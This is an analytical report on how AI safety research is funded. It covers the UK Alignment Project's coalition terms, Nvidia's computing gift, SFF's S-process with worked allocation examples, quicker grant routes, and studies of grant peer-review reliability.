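AISI gives no reason for the change, but the first round may have used up the money. In February the government presented the £27 million as money available to the fund, with the first 60 grants made and another round to come. AISI now writes that the first round alone awarded over £27 million. If so, a second round would need new money from the partners. Funds that raise money round by round have this weakness, because researchers cannot plan around a call that may not happen.

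### What the partners share

AISI screens a single pool of applicants for all the partners, but they don't have to decide jointly which ones to fund. AISI's rules let each funder in the coalition review and score applications by its own criteria. Only some funders accept companies as applicants.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the scores. Suppose two funders each have £1 million and three projects each need £1 million.

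| Project | Funder A's score | Funder B's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If each funder follows its own scores, A funds X and B funds Y. The total is then 12 by either funder's scores, and Z gets nothing even though both funders like it. If they pool their money and go by the average score, they fund Z first and then either X or Y. Funding Z and X gives a total of 16 by A's scores and 10 by B's, for an average of 13.

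Pooling thus does more good on average, but B ends up worse off than if it had spent its million alone. A funder in B's position therefore has a reason to insist on using its own criteria, and a coalition has a reason to allow it, since the funder might not join otherwise. But if every member does so, the coalition shares little beyond an application form. AISI has not published the partners' scores or said which partner paid for which project, so outsiders cannot tell how far the Alignment Project's partners each followed their own criteria.

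Canada's contribution did stay separate. Davidson reported at the launch that it was "specifically" for Canadian research. According to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026), the Canadian institute's research programme then funded four Canadian projects for one year at C$165,000 each, a total of C$660,000. The programme belongs to CIFAR, a research charity that is also a partner in the Alignment Project. Extending all four grants for a second year would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than Canada promised.

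OpenAI, by contrast, writes that its funding does not "influence the existing process" of selection. The published rules would have allowed it to, but the timing makes OpenAI's statement plausible for the first round. Applicants had to submit full proposals by mid-October 2025, and AISI planned to decide by mid-November. OpenAI announced its grant the following February, describing the proposals as already vetted, and said that its money would let the project fund more of them. At the average of £450,000 per project, £5.6 million pays for about 12. If OpenAI's account is right, its money let the board fund projects further down the list without changing the order.

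The statement is less reassuring about later rounds because it describes only OpenAI's conduct and does not bind the other partners. The rule that lets funders score applications also has no exception for companies whose products the research examines. A rule barring company partners from receiving or giving scores would be a firmer safeguard. Even then, a company could have influence, because a fund that wants a second gift has a reason to avoid research that would embarrass the donor.

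### Ownership, publication and payment

Researchers own the intellectual property they create with a grant, but they must give the Alignment Project a permanent, worldwide, royalty-free licence to use it. The licence is not exclusive, so they can still use the work themselves or license it to others. This matters little to an academic who plans to publish everything, but it means a start-up can no longer offer a buyer exclusive use of the technology.

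The project may also pass its licence on to others. AISI's summary of the terms does not limit who they can be, so a frontier developer in the coalition might be able to use the results without paying the researchers. This could be a benefit in safety research, since a method that prevents harm does the most good when every developer adopts it. But companies could then gain more from the fund than goodwill.

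AISI told applicants that any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the project, and that they should clarify the requirements before releasing results. It also said that the funding agreement is typically not negotiable. These terms favour the funders, since a researcher who wants a firm right to publish could complete the whole application before learning whether the contract contains one. Withholding a finding can be justified, for instance when it describes a new way to attack a deployed system.

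AISI pays monthly in arrears, as it does in the Challenge Fund. A one-year project with a budget of £450,000 costs an average of £37,500 a month. If each payment arrives a month after the month it covers, the host organisation will have spent £75,000 before it receives anything. A university can easily cover that, but a new nonprofit with no reserves may not be able to. AISI will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

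Payment in arrears protects public money because AISI pays only for work already done. It also favours established institutions, although the programme aims to bring in new people and ideas. AISI partly offsets this by covering all eligible costs and usually pairing independent researchers with an organisation that can manage the grant. But the agreement is with the host organisation, and it ends if the researcher moves to another university.

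Companies face different terms. Because of subsidy rules, AISI may turn down a business that has received more than £315,000 in certain British grants over three years. The project can instead offer companies venture capital in exchange for shares. The investors will want a return, and AISI warned that projects funded this way might face extra limits on publishing commercially sensitive results.

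### Other joint programmes

AI companies have different roles in different joint programmes. A company can help write the research questions, pay for the work, choose the projects or manage the fund.

| Programme | Money offered | Part played by AI companies | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF programme with Open Philanthropy | $20m over 2023 and 2024 | None known | Past |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Over $10m from 2023 | Their association runs it | No new grantees since December 2025 |
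| Alignment Project | Over £27m | Give money and computing time | 60 projects funded, no second round planned for 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety call | Up to $10m | Google DeepMind issues it jointly | No awards announced by 1 November 2026 |
| AI Forge | $750,000 to $3m per project | Helped to define the questions | Second call open to 6 November 2026 |

The NSF programme had the simplest structure, with one science agency and one foundation sharing the cost. It had no direct financial tie to frontier developers, but it also received no computing time or model access from them, which AISI's coalition can offer.

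AI Forge relies on government money but brings companies in earlier. DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies to define the problems. Experts from industry and government then agreed on 15 research challenges, and NSF expects university teams to fit their proposals to these challenges.

The same partners will help run the programme. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* describes a forum of companies, universities and government bodies that will identify, fund and manage the projects, with a nonprofit as administrator. Nearly 130 universities and other academic institutions responded to the request, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*. Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a procurement listing, lists planned funding of $750,000 to $3 million for up to one year's work.

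DARPA (2026) wants the programme to complement commercial research, and hopes that companies will invest in these lines of work once public money has reduced the risk. The companies know which problems arise in their newest systems, so their advice should make the research more useful. But they may leave out questions whose answers could cost them money, and an independent selection panel could not correct this because nobody would submit proposals on those questions.

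Google DeepMind issued the multi-agent call in June 2026 with Schmidt Sciences, a foundation; the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity; and ARIA, a public agency. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, supported it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* argues that testing one model at a time cannot reveal the risks that arise when agents with different owners interact. For example, two agents that each behave safely alone might learn to collude on prices.

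Grants run for one or two years and are capped at $300,000 in one tier and $1 million in the other. The budget could pay for 10 projects at the higher limit or about 33 at the lower. Some partners gave the application deadline as 8 August and others as 9 August. The discrepancy probably did little harm, but one shared application page would have prevented it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, set up its AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The Forum first used an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, which put some distance between the companies and the researchers they paid. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since. Manifund reports that the fund made most of its grants in 2024 and 2025 and now appears to be winding down. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

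Carmakers and the American government jointly fund research on air pollution through the Health Effects Institute, which has kept its separate structure for decades. Meridian's closure shows that hiring an administrator is a weaker arrangement. Meridian kept the fund at a distance from the companies only while it operated, and the companies' own association was the natural body to take over.

### Nvidia's gift of computing time

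In October 2026, Nvidia committed to fund $50 million of computing time a year, a much larger test of in-kind support than the AWS credits. That is about £37 million a year at the exchange rate of OpenAI's grant, more than the Alignment Project's whole budget.

Part of it will go to two new research laboratories, at the University of Oxford and University College London, and to Imperial College London. Most of it is for the wider British research community, but Nvidia's announcement does not name who will allocate that share. The partners have yet to agree on the providers, the technical design and the commercial terms.

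AISI or a research council could run an open competition for the computing time, so that a company supplied it and a public body chose who used it. The Alignment Project already works roughly this way, letting applicants request computing time along with their grants. If Nvidia or its cloud partners chose the users instead, a supplier to nearly every frontier developer would decide which British groups could run the most expensive safety experiments.

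The gift could allow work that few universities can afford. If one advanced chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $50 million pays for 20 million hours, or about 2,280 chips running all year. At $5 an hour, it pays for half as many. Either amount would let academic groups run long tests on many interacting agents, or train fairly large models to study how unsafe behaviour develops. Without that much computing power, outsiders mostly have to study small models or accept whatever access a developer gives them.

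But computing time cannot pay salaries, and it does little for the kind of projects in economic theory or mathematics that the Alignment Project funds. If nobody funds more researchers, some of the gift may go unused or go to large but unimportant experiments. A group that had already budgeted for computing can spend that money on something else, so the gift is worth about as much to the group as it would have paid. The time may be worth far less than the stated $50 million a year to a group that would not have bought any.

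The gift may also steer research. Nvidia limits it to the safety and security of agents, and the wider initiative includes work with Nvidia's own software for running agents securely. The computing time comes from British cloud companies that are Nvidia's commercial partners, so the programme brings them business and probably creates demand for Nvidia's chips. This doesn't make the research less valuable, but a British funder could not redirect the gift to study a different risk, as it could with cash.

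### What national institutes gain by cooperating

Canada's part in the Alignment Project is the clearest example of how a smaller institute can benefit from a shared fund. For at most C$1 million, Canada reached researchers through a worldwide call for proposals, and its four projects also received computing time and expert support. One of them, at the University of Alberta, is developing ways to estimate very rare failures. If a model fails once in a million uses, 10,000 ordinary tests have only about a 1% chance of catching even one failure. A method that could estimate such rare failures would help every institute that tests models, which is a good reason to share the cost.

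Reserving the money for Canadians may change less than it appears to. If the common fund would have supported the same four projects anyway, Canada's C$660,000 freed that amount for projects elsewhere. If it would have supported none of them, Canada's rule added four projects at home. The published results do not show which case applies. In both cases, Canada's minister can present the money as national spending, which probably makes it easier to contribute.

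Australia's institute joined in February 2026, but the announcements do not list its contribution. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is not on UK AISI's list of backers. It shares the initials CAISI with its Canadian counterpart, which can make the list confusing. The American institute works instead with NSF and DARPA on AI Forge (NSF, *AI Forge*), which pursues American national security goals.

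The two largest government efforts therefore run separate competitions on overlapping subjects. A shared list of funded projects would at least help them avoid paying twice for the same work. The British-led fund has awarded grants to researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford, but AI Forge accepts applications only from American universities.

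## Combining the judgements of many evaluators

When every project needs the same fixed sum, a funder can pay for those with the highest average scores until the money runs out. But most research groups could use anything from a few months' salary to several million dollars, and a score is a poor guide to how much each should get. Suppose a panel gives a new three-person group 9 out of 10 and a large institute 7. If the group can only hire two more people this year, its first $200,000 may do a great deal of good and its next $800,000 almost none, while the institute may be able to use the whole million well. Averaging the scores of a dozen evaluators does not show how the value of a grant changes with its size.

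To do the most good, a funder needs to know each project's marginal value, the good expected from the next dollar, at every level of funding. Evaluators can draw this as a curve that starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero where more money would achieve nothing. The funder then gives each successive dollar to the project with the highest marginal value at its current level of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has run its grant rounds on this principle since 2019.

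### How the S-process works

SFF recruits part-time evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, for each round. SFF (2025) explains that the S in "S-process", its method for allocating grants, stands for "simulation" because the software lets people try out many ways of delegating the money.

Each evaluator draws a marginal-value curve for each application, then revises the curves after discussing the applications with the other evaluators. Meanwhile, the funder draws a curve for each evaluator, showing how much it values the first dollar the evaluator directs and how quickly that value falls as the evaluator directs more. Evaluators whom the funder trusts more therefore direct more money.

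The software combines the two sets of curves. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), drawing on his experience of four SFF rounds, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core of the process is participants taking turns to give to whichever project they value most at that point. The funder can then adjust the final amounts.

The curves can also show how a larger budget would be divided. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities* (2025) simulated adding $5 million and $15 million to that year's round. The biosecurity charity SecureBio would have received $780,000 in the smaller simulation and only $170,000 more in the larger one. METR, which tests AI models, would have received $220,000 and then another $990,000. The evaluators probably saw an urgent but limited funding gap at SecureBio and room for much more spending at METR, a difference that a ranking could not have shown.

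### Two evaluators and three projects

Suppose a funder has $500,000 and consults two evaluators, Ada and Ben. The table shows how much good each expects from a project's first, second and third $100,000.

| Project | Ada's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| X | 9, 4, 1 | 8, 3, 1 |
| Y | 7, 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Z | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 2 |

The funder trusts Ada slightly more than Ben. It values successive steps of $100,000 at 10, 8, 6 and 3 if Ada directs them, and at 9, 7, 4 and 2 if Ben does. The five highest values are 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, so Ada directs three steps and Ben directs two, in alternating turns:

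1. Ada gives $100,000 to X, which she values at 9.
2. Ben gives $100,000 to Z, which he values at 10.
3. Ada now values a second step for X at only 4, so she gives to Y, at 7.
4. Ben gives Z its second step, at 7.
5. Ada gives Y its second step, at 6.

X ends up with $100,000, and Y and Z with $200,000 each. Z gets twice as much as X, although Ada thinks Z is worthless.

Now suppose the evaluators give each project a single score for the value of its first step, and the funder pays full requests of $300,000 in order of average score. X averages 8.5, Y 6.5 and Z 5. X takes $300,000, Y takes the remaining $200,000 and Z gets nothing. Two-fifths of the budget goes to X's second and third steps, which neither evaluator values highly.

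A third method is to average the curves and give each step to the project with the highest average. The next table compares all three methods, with grants in thousands of dollars.

| Method | X | Y | Z | Total value to Ada | Total value to Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 300 | 200 | 0 | 27 | 23 | 25 |
| Take turns (S-process) | 100 | 200 | 200 | 22 | 36 | 29 |
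| Average the curves | 100 | 300 | 100 | 27 | 33 | 30 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing scores with curves. Averaging the curves does slightly better here than taking turns, but this depends on Ada and Ben using the same scale. If Ben multiplied all his values by ten, averaging the curves would take a step from Y and give Z a second one, while taking turns would give the same result as before.

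Taking turns also protects unusual projects. If one of twelve evaluators values a project at 10 and the others at 0, its average score is 0.8, so it would probably get nothing if funding followed the average. Under the S-process, that evaluator can fund it from their own share. SFF intends this, and when announcing an earlier round it described the process as favouring projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over those that everyone is excited to fund.

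SFF also gives some weight to broad agreement by adding a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages the evaluators' curves after giving each evaluator equal influence. In 2025 this average accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 that SFF recommended for FAR.AI. The average added nothing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, which got $1.56 million from one group of three evaluators and $46,000 from another group of six.

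Such cases were common. Of the 88 grants in 2025, 30 came from a single group of evaluators, with nothing from the other two groups or from the average. The average directed only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million, so it would have left out many projects in any case. SFF publishes amounts by group, so its results do not show how many grants depended on one person.

When only one evaluator favours a project, that evaluator may understand it better than the others or may be overestimating it. The unilateralist's curse can arise within a single round through the second possibility. Comparing the outcomes of the 30 grants with those of the broadly supported ones would help to show which possibility is more common.

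### How evaluators can distort the result

Averaging gives evaluators a reason to exaggerate. If Ben claimed that Z's second step was worth 10 instead of 7, its average would rise from 3.5 to 5. It would then rank above Y's third step, which averages 4.5, and Ben's total would rise from 33 to 36.

When evaluators take turns, an evaluator gains nothing by inflating every value, because only the order of their own choices matters. But they can gain by hiding their enthusiasm for a project that someone else will fund. Suppose Ada pretends that X is worthless and spends all three of her turns on Y. Ben first funds Z and then pays for X himself. Ada's total rises from 22 to 27. If Ben also pretends not to like X, it gets nothing, and both are worse off than if they had been honest. The same thing happens when two funders each wait for the other to pay for a project they both favour.

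Mowshowitz says evaluators can game the system to some extent, but not without making it obvious. That is plausible in a group of twelve who read one another's notes. The funder's control over the final weights also helps, because an evaluator caught gaming the system can lose influence over the budget.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* argues that evaluators competing for a funder's trust will say what the funder wants to hear and recommend what the funder will enjoy funding. Oliver Habryka, who helped build SFF's software and now runs Lightcone Commons, replies in the same post that a foundation's staff share a reputation and so present a united front. In the S-process, by contrast, evaluators with different worldviews criticise one another's recommendations. His reply is strongest for a funder who reads those criticisms, since a busy funder who looks only at the final list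 benefits much less from them.

Evaluators' honest mistakes may matter more than their strategic behaviour. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the 2026 evaluators, describes an experienced colleague whose curves gave no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the critic objected. Someone who thought they might be that colleague replied that the numbers made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the critique.

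Matching pledges make the curves harder to draw. SFF introduced these pledges in 2025, and under them the funder pays only if other donors also give. The software favours applicants who accept them, because it counts the outside money that a pledge should attract. A one-to-one pledge of $100,000 could bring a project $200,000, but some of the other donors might have given anyway. The critic suspects that several evaluators left the pledge settings at their defaults, and that their curves therefore did not reflect their real views.

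### The 2026 round

SFF closed applications for its 2026 main round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. Manifund reports a total of $63.13 million across 115 grants, more than twice the $28 million upper end of SFF's estimate. Jaan Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of this and Dustin Moskovitz $29.03 million.

Twelve evaluators worked in three groups, or tracks. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, created in 2024, have separate evaluators who focus on those values. The table compares the results with the estimates SFF gave applicants.

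| Source of recommendations | Evaluators | Estimate for 2026 | Result in 2026 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $10–20m | $13.49m | $14.97m |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4m | $31.22m | $13.99m |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4m | $8.02m | $1.80m |
| Synthetic Mean | simulated | none | $10.40m | $3.58m |

SFF did not necessarily recommend all of the Freedom Track's $31 million for projects about freedom, because evaluators in every track can assess all eligible applications. In 2025, they often considered applications outside their own track. The Freedom Track's evaluators directed $14 million that year, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million.

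The track totals show that three people directed 49% of the money in 2026, an average of about $10.4 million each, compared with about $2.2 million for each Main Track evaluator. The S-process allows this because it lets funders rely most on the people they trust most. But this concentration means the round drew on a narrower range of judgement than the number of evaluators suggests.

The estimates do little to help applicants plan. SFF's list of announcements shows that every main round from late 2022 through 2026 exceeded its estimate. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the process itself causes some of this uncertainty, because funders settle the total budget and each evaluator's share only at the end. Until then, even the evaluators have little idea how much an applicant will receive.

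The number of applications also strained the 2026 round, rising to about 200 from 120 the year before. SFF expected evaluators to spend 30 hours in total, and they had to form opinions on at least 50 applications, which left at most 36 minutes for each on average. The critic recalls having one hour in a first pass to score 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each, and doubts they read any application in full.

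Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs SFF, replied that evaluators divided up the closer reading and only had to skim the rest. Mowshowitz, who remains positive about the process overall, also says it was breaking down under the number of applications. The critic still guesses that SFF's decisions achieve more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget.

### The panel and the power to stop grants

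In an update on 9 September 2026, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, said that SFC had not taken forward some applications that evaluators had recommended funding. He also admitted that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators.

SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains how this can happen. SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps make, so it reserves the right to decline any of them. It is most likely to decline a grant when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. The page does not give the number of grants SFC declined. SFC has also said that it does not want to recommend funding for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

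SFC can veto grants, and it used the opinions of its panel of nine outside organisations when deciding which to refuse. Panel members could give a positive or negative opinion on each grant or abstain. The panel itself has no veto, although early messages wrongly gave it one. Ashkie has taken responsibility for those messages, which SFC attributes to internal confusion about the panel's role.

Four members have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC chose organisations that it had worked with or recommended for funding, and it values advice from those active in the same area as a proposed grant. Organisations in the same area may know the applicant's work well, but they may also compete with the applicant for money. SFC typically tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative.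 Only its staff and the funders see who gave each opinion, so an applicant cannot find out whether a rival opposed its grant.

Funders can also change their minds after SFF publishes its results. On 3 October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for one researcher because of his public statements, though he had already received an early grant.

### Faster ways to say yes

Five months is a long wait for a project that cannot start without money. Several other routes are meant to be quicker, usually because one person can approve a grant. The table compares them with SFF's main round.

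| Route | Who can say yes alone | Who can stop a grant | What is public | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF main round | A funder, or an evaluator within the share a funder gives them | SFC or the funder | Grants, with amounts by track | Five months, once a year |
| Speculation Grants | Any of about 40 people, from their own budget | SFC | Amounts for organisations that the main round also recommends | Faster than the main round |
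| Lightcone Commons round | Any funder, for its own money | Only that funder, though Lightcone can refuse to handle the payment | Names of evaluators and some funders, but no grant list by 1 November 2026 | About two months after the deadline in the first round |
| Lightcone direct grants | An invited grantor | The funder, if it asks to review grants first | No list by 1 November 2026 | Immediate if the funder requires no review |
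| Manifund regranting | Any regrantor | Other regrantors cannot | Proposals and grants | Often days |
| grantmaking.ai | Not a single reviewer, since endorsement did not guarantee money | Those who screen applications or make the final selection | Results of the round | One round, which closed in July 2026 |

Speculation Grants are SFF's own quicker route. SFF's 40 Speculators each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, and together they approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. A Speculation Grant also guarantees an applicant a place in the slower main round, and more than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had received one. An applicant therefore needs to convince only one Speculator to reach the twelve evaluators, but has little chance of reaching them otherwise.

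The main round's evaluators later endorsed most of this early spending. In 2025, Speculators had already paid out about $6.7 million, and only $0.59 million of it exceeded what the evaluators eventually recommended for the same organisations. These figures may leave out organisations that the evaluators did not recommend. The evaluators could also see which projects Speculators had backed, so their recommendations were not fully independent of the Speculators' choices.

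Lightcone Commons opens a version of the S-process to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. Habryka (2026) says in *Lightcone Commons* that funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $4 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000. The larger funder pays $80,000 of the first $100,000, and the smaller one pays the other $20,000 plus the remaining $50,000. Funders therefore gain less by waiting for someone else to pay, but a funder can still avoid paying its share by hiding its interest.

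Habryka estimates that a funder needs only two or three hours for a round if they bring a trusted evaluator, about 10 if they want to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 if they want to assess projects directly. Evaluators can skip applications outside their field, which should prevent some of the overload in SFF's round.

No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. Lightcone may decline to handle a payment, but the funder can then pay the project directly. This removes the bottleneck that SFC created in 2026, but it also removes a check on harmful projects.

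Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. If the first round reaches the $45 million that Lightcone expects, the fees could total up to $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 confirmed evaluators. The fee gives good evaluators a reason to take part. But it rewards them for persuading funders, whether or not the projects succeed, and an evaluator who advises a funder to give less earns less.

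Lightcone expected its first recommendations around 23 October. By 1 November it had published no results, though the forecasting company Manifold Markets said funders in the round had agreed to grant it $275,000. Lightcone now aims to hold a round every month, and Habryka has said he hopes to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks.

Manifund's regranting is simpler because each regrantor decides alone. From the start of 2026 to 1 November, Manifund moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects across its whole platform, an average of about $42,000 per project. Anyone can read the proposals, so other donors and critics can respond to them. But this makes the platform a poor fit for sensitive work, because an applicant cannot easily describe a security weakness in public.

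In its first round, grantmaking.ai received 581 applications, rejected 143 in an initial screening, and gave the 33 successful applicants an average of about $30,000 each. If each application took five hours to write, applicants spent about 2,900 hours in total, 94% of them on proposals that received no funding. Some of that work may still lead to funding, because Lightcone imported applications into its own first round.

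## Judging the technical quality of proposals

Every method of combining judgements depends on how good those judgements are. A reviewer who gives a proposal 7 out of 10 may mean that the method is sound, that the idea is new or that the applicants are impressive. A funder that cannot tell which of these the reviewer meant cannot use the score well.

### Five questions behind one score

A proposal is technically sound if its methods could answer its question. It is novel if the answer would be new, and relevant if the answer would help prevent serious harm from AI. The team is able enough if its members could carry out the proposed work. The difference the grant would make is how much the outcome with the money would differ from the outcome without it.

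Averaging these five scores lets strength in one make up for complete failure in another. If a proposal scores 9 on each of the first four and 0 on the difference it would make, its average is 7.2, even though funding it would achieve nothing.

For example, a well-known university group might ask for $300,000 to extend a robustness test. The project has a 90% chance of succeeding, which would be worth 10 units of good, and there is a 90% chance that someone else would pay for it if this funder refused. The grant therefore adds an expected 0.9 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.9 units, plus whatever good the other funder does with any money it saves.

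Two mathematicians ask for the same sum to develop an untested theory of how AI systems form goals. They have a 5% chance of success, success would be worth 100 units, and there is a 10% chance that someone else would fund them. Their grant adds 0.05 × 100 × 0.9 = 4.5 units, five times as much as the university group's. A panel that looks mainly at methods and track records would still choose the university group.

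The mathematicians' advantage depends heavily on the 5% estimate. If their true chance is 1%, the two grants are worth the same, and nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance by reading a proposal. A funder could instead pay $30,000 for the step most likely to fail, then decide whether to fund the rest.

Novelty probably deserves the least weight as a separate criterion. Repeating an influential safety experiment is not novel, but it can be very valuable if many developers rely on the result.

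The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest American funder of medical research, has tried to separate some of these qualities. *What ails the NIH peer review study sections* (Marian, 2023) describes the agency's plan to score importance separately from rigour and feasibility, and to leave expertise and resources unscored. Reviewers would still consider all of these when giving a single score for overall impact, so the plan makes their reasoning easier to see but doesn't stop them from mixing the qualities in that score.

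### One proposal, several verdicts

Suppose a university team has a better way to measure how easily users can jailbreak current chatbots (trick them into ignoring their safety training). If the team doesn't get a grant, its department will pay for a smaller version of the project.

The proposal would suit the call for technical research that Coefficient Giving issued when it was still named Open Philanthropy. The call listed 21 research areas, starred the funder's favourites, and marked some others with a dagger to show that proposals in those areas would face a high bar (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Jailbreaks were in a starred area.

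The team would find it harder to get funding from the Alignment Project, because its priority questions concern AI systems that themselves attempt dangerous actions. The department's money would not hurt the team's application, because none of the five criteria in the Alignment Project's *Application Guidance* concerns whether the work would happen without the grant.

That question matters more to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spin-off from the Long-Term Future Fund. *Our grantmaking process* explains that the fund considers how a project would use additional money as well as the value of its existing work. The fund also accepts a high risk of failure when success would be very valuable, and compares itself to a venture capital firm. It would probably value only the difference between the small version of the jailbreak project and the large one.

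*My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* favours technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. A better test of today's chatbots is unlikely to qualify, so the individual grantmaker behind the strategy would probably refuse to fund one.

These funders could all agree that the method is sound and still reach different decisions without any of them making a mistake.

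### Who judges, and how they err

| Who decides | Examples | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Academic panel | NIH review groups | Favours safe work, and close decisions depend on who is on the panel |
| Programme manager with discretion | ARPA-E, the American energy research agency | One person's mistaken theory can shape a whole programme |
| In-house research staff | Coefficient Giving, AISI's Challenge Fund | Overlooks work outside the staff's own research interests |
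| Single trusted grantmaker | Manifund's regrantors, SFF's Speculators | One person's errors go uncorrected, and strangers get less attention |

The evidence about panels is the most extensive. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) summarises studies in which evaluators marked down work intellectually distant from their own and one reviewer's criticism carried disproportionate weight in a group. A systematic review of 105 studies concluded that bias against innovative work is the clearest documented effect of grant peer review.

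*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences in individual scientists. In the survey, 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that AI models had generated from the scientists' own papers. When deciding which ideas to adopt, the scientists gave an idea's probability of being true more than twice the weight of its novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own.

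Programme managers can correct for this caution. At ARPA-E, a programme director can overrule the reviewers. Wang reports that Goldstein and Kearney's 2024 study found that directors preferred proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and that this preference did not significantly reduce short-term project performance. But short-term performance cannot show whether the riskier projects eventually succeeded.

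In-house researchers can question applicants, read their code and help them improve a weak plan. But they tend to be best at judging work close to their own. A team of interpretability researchers may find flaws in an interpretability proposal that an outside panel would miss, but turn down a good proposal in economic theory because nobody on the team can judge it.

A single grantmaker can back an idea that a committee would reject, and some funders give each member of a review panel the same power. Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has let each reviewer guarantee funding for one proposal. The NSF has proposed trials of this mechanism, called a golden ticket.

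Wang tested the reasoning behind golden tickets on 10,625 papers that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. One method selected papers with an unusually large gap between their highest and second-highest scores, a sign of a lone supporter. Another selected the rejected papers with the highest average scores. When each method could select a number of papers equal to 10% of those accepted, the papers with the highest averages later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with a lone supporter (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The papers with a lone supporter did about as well as papers drawn at random.

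Wang's study directly tested whether a lone high score carries special information and found none, which counts against SFF's preference for projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund. The result doesn't refute that preference, because citations measure academic attention rather than reductions in risk. ICLR's reviewers also only gave scores, whereas an SFF evaluator or the holder of a golden ticket has to decide how to allocate a limited budget or use a single vote, and may choose more carefully.

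### How often reviewers agree

Reviewer reliability is how consistently independent reviewers score the same proposal. A value of 1 means all the variation in scores comes from differences between proposals, and a value of 0 means none does.

Elizabeth Pier and colleagues reproduced NIH's review process and compared 43 reviewers' ratings and written critiques of the same group of 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality. But Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains that NIH had eventually funded all 25, some at once and others after revision. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers could not rank good applications consistently, not that they would fail to recognise a bad one.

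Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a larger sample of 412 scientists, who reviewed 48 NIH applications, with about 26 reviewers per application. NIH had initially rejected half of the applications but later funded revised versions. For overall impact, the average of three reviewers had a reliability of only about 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the lead investigator, perhaps because past grants and papers are easy to count. They agreed much less about a project's significance, for which it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5.

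*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large study and covers ordinary funding decisions, including many outright rejections. It gathered 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of them. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, while reviewers responsible for an in-depth assessment disagreed about 6% less.

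Adjusting every score for its reviewer's usual strictness would have cut disagreement between reviewers by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers read particular applications, so clearer criteria and more time are likely to help more than training reviewers to use the scale the same way.

Some studies report higher agreement among reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that it was very high in a European Union research scheme, and suggests this may be partly because the proposals were generally good. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers will seem to agree even if they cannot rank the proposals. One of the four funders Hesselberg studied had both the smallest disagreements and the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together.

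The best evidence from machine learning comes from NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 one.

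| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

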